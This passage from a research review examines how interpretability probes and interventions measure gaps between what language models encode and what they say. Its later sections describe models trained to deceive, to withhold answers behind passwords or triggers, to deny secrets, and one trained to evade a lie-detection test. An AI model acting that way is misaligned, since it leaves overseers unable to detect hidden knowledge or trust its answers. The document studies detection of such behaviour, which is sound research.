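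Three tests led to this conclusion. First, a linear probe predicted the count from the hidden state at the last token. In the 1B model, it explained more than 99 per cent of the variation from the first layer onwards, including at the layer where the wrong answer took over. Second, Venkatesh applied the model's output map to each layer and recorded the highest-scoring number. This was the final wrong answer from layer 14 of 16 onwards in the 1B model and from layer 26 of 28 onwards in the 3B model. Third, he repeated this before and after each part of those two layers. In the 3B model, the highest-scoring number was 10 before and after attention, and 14 after the MLP.

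He then disabled the suspect blocks by setting their output to zero or, in the 3B model, by replacing it with their average output on lists of different words.

| Apples in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B model, unchanged | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 of 6 |
| 1B model, block set to zero | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 0 of 6 |
| 3B model, block set to zero | 8 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 1 of 6 |
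| 3B model, block set to its average | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 3 of 6 |

The ablations show that the blocks affect the answer, but not that they prevent a correct count from reaching the output. In the 1B model, removing the block corrected no wrong answers and made the only correct answer wrong. The layer readout suggests why. Just before the block, the leading number was 12 for every list tested from 8 to 15 apples, so it was right only for the list of 12. In the 3B model, the leading number was 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12. Replacing that block with its average did help, and the output margin moved towards the correct answer at every length.

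The evidence that the model encodes the count is also weak. The probe used only 13 prompts, one for each list length from 3 to 15. Every extra apple makes the prompt longer, so the probe may have detected the position of the last token instead of the count. Its data included no mixed lists, such as nine apples and a banana, which would separate the number of apples from the length of the list. The larger Qwen2.5-3B correctly counts ten apples but also answers 10 when one of the ten words is "banana", as a model that tracks length would. The block-level tests used one prompt per condition. Repeating each behavioural test ten times added little, because the models always chose their most likely token and gave identical answers.

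The role of format is clearer. Separating the apples with commas, line breaks or vertical bars made the 3B model answer correctly, and its late block then pushed towards the right answer instead of the wrong one. The model also answered correctly when the prompt began "How many times does the word 'apple' appear", even though the block still pushed towards 14. Other parts of the network evidently help determine whether the model gives the wrong number.

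### Realigning multiple-choice answers

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained two linear probes on the same hidden states. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. They measured the gap by how often the knowledge probe and the model choose the same option, and by how much their probabilities for the options differ.

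Their intervention, KAPPA, changes the hidden state so that the prediction probe gives the knowledge probe's scores:

h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(s_know − s_pred)

The columns of W are the prediction probe's weight vectors, and s_pred and s_know are the prediction and knowledge probes' scores for the options. The edit is the smallest change to the internal state h that makes s_pred equal to s_know. Suppose there is a single option, and the prediction probe's score is the first number in the state while the knowledge probe's score is the second. The edit then changes the state (2, −1) to (−1, −1). The full method can also exaggerate the knowledge probe's scores.

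The table shows accuracy when Park and colleagues changed six layers. BBQ tests for social stereotypes, and the two BBH rows cover collections of reasoning and language puzzles.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after | Knowledge probe | Qwen2.5 7B, before and after | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.6% → 36.6% | 36.6% | 47.8% → 49.2% | 50.3% |
| BBH, algorithmic | 45.1% → 50.1% | 50.7% | 51.0% → 53.6% | 55.4% |
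| BBH, language | 59.6% → 60.2% | 63.5% | 61.1% → 63.6% | 66.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 56.7% → 73.5% | 76.3% | 58.8% → 64.1% | 80.1% |
| BBQ, age | 59.9% → 76.8% | 89.1% | 83.2% → 85.5% | 92.5% |
| BBQ, religion | 67.6% → 68.8% | 78.1% | 79.6% → 80.5% | 80.3% |

Accuracy rose in every row, so the prediction probe's directions influence the model's choice. But the formula would also work if s_know came from a separate classifier that read only the question and options. If that classifier were as accurate as the probe, the gain might be just as large. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can write a better answer into the hidden state, but not that the model already had that answer in a form its later layers could use.

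On BBQ, part of the gain may come from a bias towards certain options, much like the misplaced threshold in the logic test. "Undetermined" is the right answer to about half of the questions, but Llama chose it in only 13 to 27 per cent of cases, while the knowledge probe chose it in 38 to 51 per cent. A simple comparison would be to add a constant to that option's score.

The agreement measure can also make a gap look larger than it is. Llama and its knowledge probe disagreed most often on GSM8K (46 per cent of questions), but the probe got only 37 per cent right. Some of these disagreements may therefore have been between two wrong answers.

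Probes trained on one set of questions usually transferred poorly to another. When Qwen wrote free answers to TruthfulQA questions instead of choosing from options, the intervention raised its accuracy slightly, from 41.7 to 44.2 per cent. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 91.6 to 90.7 per cent.

### Needing a tool and calling one

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that can either answer directly or call a calculator or search engine. The study counted a tool as necessary if the model, working without it, got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts. By this standard, four models made the wrong choice about whether to call a tool on 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 per cent of TruthfulQA questions.

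One probe predicted whether the model needed a tool, and another predicted whether it would call one. In the late layers at the last token, from which the model predicts its next word, the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models often encode the need for a tool but don't call one.

Perpendicular directions are weak evidence of such a break, because probes along perpendicular directions can still always give the same output. For example, if the hidden state is always (1, 1) or (−1, −1), a probe that reads the first number gives the same output as one that reads the second.

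The intervention tested only the second probe. Pushing hidden states along the "call" direction corrected 94.5 to 100 per cent of the wrong choices in arithmetic and 66.2 to 99.1 per cent in TruthfulQA. Cheng and colleagues applied it only to questions on which the model had chosen wrongly, so every change counted as a correction. They did not steer along the "need" direction, because no output directly shows whether a model represents a tool as necessary. But if doing so made calls more frequent, that would be evidence that the model uses this information in choosing whether to call a tool.

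In a further test, they left the hidden states unchanged and used the "need" probe's output to force or block the token that starts a tool call. The table compares the share of wrong choices on held-out questions with the share that would result from never calling a tool. The second share is calculated from the study's counts for all questions.

| Model and questions | Model decides | Probe decides | Never call a tool |
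|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

Most of Qwen's improvement on arithmetic requires no probe, because the model calls the calculator too often. The probe adds much more for Llama. These figures measure whether calls match the definition of need. Cheng and colleagues did not report whether the models' final answers became more accurate.

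### How interventions mislead

A patch can produce exactly the predicted output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The network uses only h₃, because the output ignores h₁ and h₂ is always zero. Running the network on 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1). Patching in the value from a run on 5, but only along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂, changes the state to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch only seems to have found where the network stores its input. It took the difference between the two inputs from h₁, which has no effect on the output, and moved part of it into h₂, which is normally inactive.

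Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small, a language model, on unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives a drink to someone. The model should complete the sentence with "Mary". They searched an MLP layer for a direction that carries the order of the names. Patching along it reduced the output margin between the right and wrong names by 46.7 per cent on average. They then removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, which should make no difference if the model really uses the direction. The reduction fell to 13.5 per cent, and patching the whole MLP layer did not reduce the margin. By contrast, a direction in the hidden state passed between layers kept nearly all its effect in the same check, and patching along it made the model choose the wrong name in 74.8 per cent of cases.

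Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The toy network supports part of the objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer makes the suspicious direction take the role of h₃, so the difference between the real pathway and the false one depends on the choice of axes. In GPT-2 Small, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

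Another warning sign is a patched state unlike any that the network produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention create such states, and gives artificial examples in which they activate hidden pathways and falsely confirm a hypothesis. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, measures how far a patched activation a lies from normal ones:

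D = √((a − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the normal activations and Σ is their covariance. The library flags any D above 2 by default. This cut-off needs care because D grows with the number of dimensions. An ordinary state with 768 values that follow a bell curve has a D of about 28.

A model may use information even if deleting it from one layer leaves the output unchanged. After Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers still recovered most of it when the input included the word itself. Makelov and colleagues note that backup components may also take over when another component fails.

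Failed steering is weak evidence that a model does not use information. Steering almost never changed the models' answers about technical drawings to "parallel", but the researchers might have chosen the wrong direction, layer or strength. The frequency ablations in modular addition were easier to interpret because Nanda and colleagues had already worked out the network's algorithm.

### Predictions to make before an intervention

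An intervention tests a gap measure best when the measure predicts a specific answer, not just an improvement. If a hidden state holds the count that the model would give without a faulty block, then disabling that block and copying the state from a list of twelve apples into a run on a list of nine should make the model answer 12. That answer is wrong for the prompt, so a general improvement in counting could not produce it. Copying states from lists of twelve words that contain only nine apples would show whether the state holds the number of apples or the length of the list.

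The measure should also predict how much accuracy will change. The hypothetical model answers 55 per cent of yes/no questions correctly, while a probe gets 90 per cent right. If an intervention makes the output follow the probe, accuracy should rise to about 90 per cent, and the model should start to make the probe's mistakes on the other 10 per cent. Researchers need to choose the intervention's layer, direction and strength using separate questions, and to state which other answers should stay the same.

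Two comparisons would make accidental success less likely. The first is a random change of the same size, which should have much less effect. The second is to write answers into the model's internal state from a classifier that sees only the question. If this classifier is as accurate as the probe and the model improves just as much, the improvement is not evidence that the model had encoded the answers itself.

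## Networks whose internal knowledge is known in advance

For most networks, the only evidence of what the hidden states encode comes from the measure being tested. The strongest check is to apply the measure where the right result is known in advance, because researchers designed the task, taught the network a particular fact or tried to remove one. The check also needs networks that lack the knowledge. Suppose a measure gives a positive result for 90 of 100 networks that have the knowledge and 60 of 100 that don't. It misses only 10 of the networks that have it, but 60 of its 150 positive results are wrong. The hard mazes, where a probe with plenty of labels found almost nothing, were a negative case of this kind.

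### A game with known intermediate sums

Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained small recurrent networks on a game whose intermediate quantities are all known exactly. A board has five slots, and each of four records adds a mass of 2 to 9 twelfths to one of them. Only the total in slot 1 matters for the prediction. It makes the board low (up to 12 twelfths), neutral (13 to 23) or high (24 or more). A high board switches a hidden mode on, a low board switches it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The mode then sets the probabilities for the next board:

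| Mode | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| On | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The network reads the records and outputs these three probabilities. To do this well, it has to combine slot 1 with the history of earlier boards, but it does not need the other four totals.

Tsiokos separates several things people might mean by saying that a network "knows" the totals. The totals are recoverable if a probe can read them from the hidden state, computed if an output trained to produce them is exactly right, accessible if they reach the prediction, and preserved if they survive further training updates.

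A linear probe recovered the slot-1 total on 97–98 per cent of new boards, up from 26–37 per cent before training. For the other slots, its accuracy fell from 24–37 per cent to 5–10 per cent. In a variant where the prediction could depend on any slot, the probe recovered all five totals on 88–95 per cent of boards. In both cases, its accuracy was high only for the totals that the task required.

A probe with one hidden layer still recovered the other totals on about 38 per cent of boards, so the low figures do not mean that the networks had discarded them. The linear probe also gave rare totals as much weight as common ones, which lowers its ordinary accuracy. Tsiokos knows the value of every total, but has no independent way of knowing whether a trained network encodes it.

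Good recoverability did not guarantee good predictions either. On ordinary sequences, the average error was at most 0.0003 bits. On specially constructed histories, the largest error was about 0.25 in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The two rows of the table are exactly 0.25 apart, so the worst prediction was about as wrong as if the network had reversed the mode. In later runs, three networks misclassified a total of 473 boards, 433 of which had a slot-1 total near a cut-off (11 to 13 or 23 to 25 twelfths).

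### Connecting the sums to the prediction

Some networks had a second output, which Tsiokos trained to produce the totals. It got all five right on 79 to 84 per cent of the 24,435 possible boards. Yet on 326 to 770 boards per network, this output put slot 1 in the right category while the prediction matched a different category.

Tsiokos then used the stated totals to make the prediction. The table shows the number of boards on which the prediction was wrong in each of three training runs. It also includes two conditions in which the network received the exact totals as input.

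| Totals available to the prediction | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second output, not connected | 331 | 725 | 637 |
| Second output, connected as a fixed copy | 259 | 69 | 58 |
| Second output, connected and still training | 117 | 43 | 39 |
| Exact totals, one input unit per possible value | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Exact totals, as fractions | 317 | 121 | 10 |

Connection cut the misreads by a factor of 1.3 to 17, although no connected network passed all the study's tests. Part of the gain may have come from undoing harm caused by the second output, since networks trained on the prediction alone in a related experiment misread only 58, 328 and 87 boards. Connection also adds a new route and involves new training, so the experiment shows that the totals can help, but not how the original networks made their predictions. The conditions in the last two rows supply exactly the same totals,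 so comparing them shows how much the form of the information matters.

The network's ability to produce correct totals was easily lost in further training. Tsiokos started from a network that gave the correct totals for all 1,555 possible sequences of masses in one slot, and trained it on the prediction alone. After a single update, the totals were still correct for 393, 5 and 518 sequences in the three runs. With a learning rate ten times smaller, they were correct for 1,468 to 1,554. There were no errors when Tsiokos blocked the prediction's gradient from reaching that part of the network.

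Tsiokos also tried an interchange intervention in the variant that uses all five slots, replacing the part of the hidden state that seemed to hold one total with the same part from a board that differed only in that total. The procedure passed its checks on known cases. The prediction always followed the swap in a network that received exact totals, and never did when the swap changed nothing. When Tsiokos deliberately disturbed the other slots too, the selectivity check detected this in 926 to 968 of 1,024 cases.

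On the trained networks, however, 188 to 436 of 1,024 swaps changed the decoded total of another slot. A change in the prediction could then have come from the wrong total, so the test could not show whether the networks used the right one. The method relies on a rotation of the hidden state that gives each total its own coordinates. No such rotation exists if a network stores the totals along overlapping directions, which may be why the test failed.

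These are exact counts for one game. The networks have about 40,000 parameters, each condition has only three runs, and one author designed the game, the tests and the theory that motivated them.

### Recognising the true answer among decoys

Police examiners sometimes show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and look for a stronger bodily response to the true one. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, applies this idea to multiple-choice questions. The method takes the hidden state h at the last token of each option. From questions that the model answers correctly when nothing prompts it to hide the answer, it calculates a direction:

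w = average of (h for the correct option − mean h for the decoys)

For a new question, each option's score is h·w, and the option with the highest score counts as the one the model recognises.

Dingeto instructed eight models to answer wrongly. The method still picked the correct option 70 to 87 per cent of the time on questions the models could answer, compared with 28 to 40 per cent on questions they could not, where guessing gives 25 per cent. The next table shows results for versions of Gemma 2 9B altered by other training.

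| Version of the model | Correct option recognised | Same, for unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly unless a trigger appears | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Answers properly only with a password | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Circuit-broken, a safeguard against harmful output | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| After unlearning of hazardous knowledge | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Trained to evade the test | 0.34 | 0.31 |

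The figure in the fourth row was 0.85 before unlearning, and the drop was partly specific to the targeted subject. When Dingeto targeted only cybersecurity, recognition fell to 0.34 in that subject, but it also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry.

The last two rows are nearly the same, although the model in the last row still answered 71 per cent of questions correctly when its trigger appeared. A low score therefore does not prove that the knowledge is gone. The unlearned model is also an uncertain negative case. The unlearning method misdirects the hidden states for the targeted content, which the test measures, and Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can bring back some of the knowledge. The test also cannot distinguish knowledge that a model has lost from knowledge it never had.

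The test detects the option that the model treats as correct, so if the model has learned a misconception, the test should pick the misconception. Some option always has the highest score, so the test also returns an answer for questions the model cannot answer. To detect withholding, Dingeto subtracts the score of the option the model gave from the highest score. In the first model in the table, this difference separated withheld answers from unknown ones with an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for a detector based on the model's outputs. The AUCs were 0.89 and 0.85 for the password-locked model, and 0.85 and 0.86 for the circuit-broken one. Most of the evidence of withholding was therefore available without access to hidden states.

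### Models trained to answer wrongly on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on Alice's prompts alone, then tested whether the probes still found the correct answer in Bob's. Their score is

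share of the gap recovered = (probe's AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor from one trained on Bob's wrong answers in Bob's prompts. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between them. When it was trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it recovered 75 per cent of the gap, with an AUC of 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

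In the harder test, recovery was 92 per cent for the sentiment of reviews but 40 per cent for science questions. For capital cities the score was −1.03, which means little because the floor and ceiling were only 0.04 apart. Probes on middle layers tended to find the correct answer, whereas probes on later layers sometimes followed Bob's errors. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe can learn to detect either.

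A model that answers correctly for Alice does not necessarily work out the correct answer for Bob. In the addition task it probably has to, because Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and the name comes after the sum. Judging whether one sentence implies another is a better test, because the name comes first and Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not". The best method still recovered 86 per cent of the gap on this task.

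Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also checked for false alarms. They trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. The secret was a taboo word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. A smaller language model tried to guess it. Tokens and features read from the middle layers helped it guess in most settings. The same readings from the original model, before it had learned the secret, did not help, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

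For two of the three kinds of secret, the most effective approach needed no internal access. When the researchers made a model continue a reply that began "My secret is:", the guesser succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Internal methods did worse on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without representing the secret internally. Even when a model has certainly learned a fact, an internal method may be correct to find it absent from the hidden state on a particular prompt.

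### Models that may not hold the planted belief

A model trained to say something false may represent it as true, or may only learn which words to produce. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive or hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They therefore trained 13 new models, such as one that treats every user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. They kept only training examples in which the written reasoning clearly showed the belief.

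The gender models also used the planted gender on tasks outside the training data, such as translating a sentence into French when the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. They did so in 60 per cent of cases for one base model and 78 per cent for the other. The target was below 100 per cent because some neutral answers would also have been correct.

The next table compares lies that models were prompted to tell with lies they were trained to tell. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rates for lies and for honest answers.

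| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Output scores on unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The cut-off causes part of the collapse, as in the logic test. The first probe's accuracy is close to guessing, but its AUC is still 0.75. Cooney and colleagues had set the cut-off to flag 1 per cent of replies to ordinary requests, and that cut-off did not suit the trained models. The fall in AUC shows that the signal also weakened.

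A language model that judged the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but the selection of training examples favoured it. The difficulty is general because researchers cannot prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says unless they already have a way to detect the lie. They can therefore only build test cases in which some method can detect the lie. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this circularity.

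### Planted and ordinary knowledge

Planted knowledge can be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. The average difference between their hidden states revealed what the training had been about. A language model given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details. Adding unrelated text to the training data mostly removed the traces. Cywiński and colleagues also found that internal methods worked unrealistically well on their first taboo-word models, so they retrained the models with ten unrelated examples for every one about the secret.

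Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether models represent planted facts the same way as ordinary ones. They trained models on 40,000 invented documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that cakes bake at 450°F. A probe trained on general knowledge classified most such claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It was much less likely to do so for claims that contradict basic science or history.

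A stricter probe did find differences in hidden states. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 true and 20 false facts in one model, added 20 true facts that it had already learned, and trained a probe to separate true from false on all topics but one. On the remaining topic, the probe identified most of the planted falsehoods. It failed on every claim about events after the model's training data ended, and on three of five plausible claims about earlier events. A difference in hidden states need not mean that the model represents a claim as false. The probe may have detected expressions of surprise, which were more common in the invented documents than in ordinary web text.

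These results support using plausible planted facts as test cases if the training data are varied and include plenty of unrelated text. They are weaker evidence about secrets that a model acquires over many stages of training, which Cywiński and colleagues think may be spread more widely across its hidden states.

Researchers can avoid fine-tuning artefacts by planting facts from the start of training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then taught them to answer questions about some of these people and tested them on the rest. The models got 9.7 per cent of the answers right when each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, and 96.6 per cent when each had several differently worded and reordered versions. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) cites earlier findings that small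 models trained on these biographies store and use facts much as large ones do. Researchers who use planted facts as ground truth therefore cannot assume that a model can retrieve a fact just because it was in the training text.
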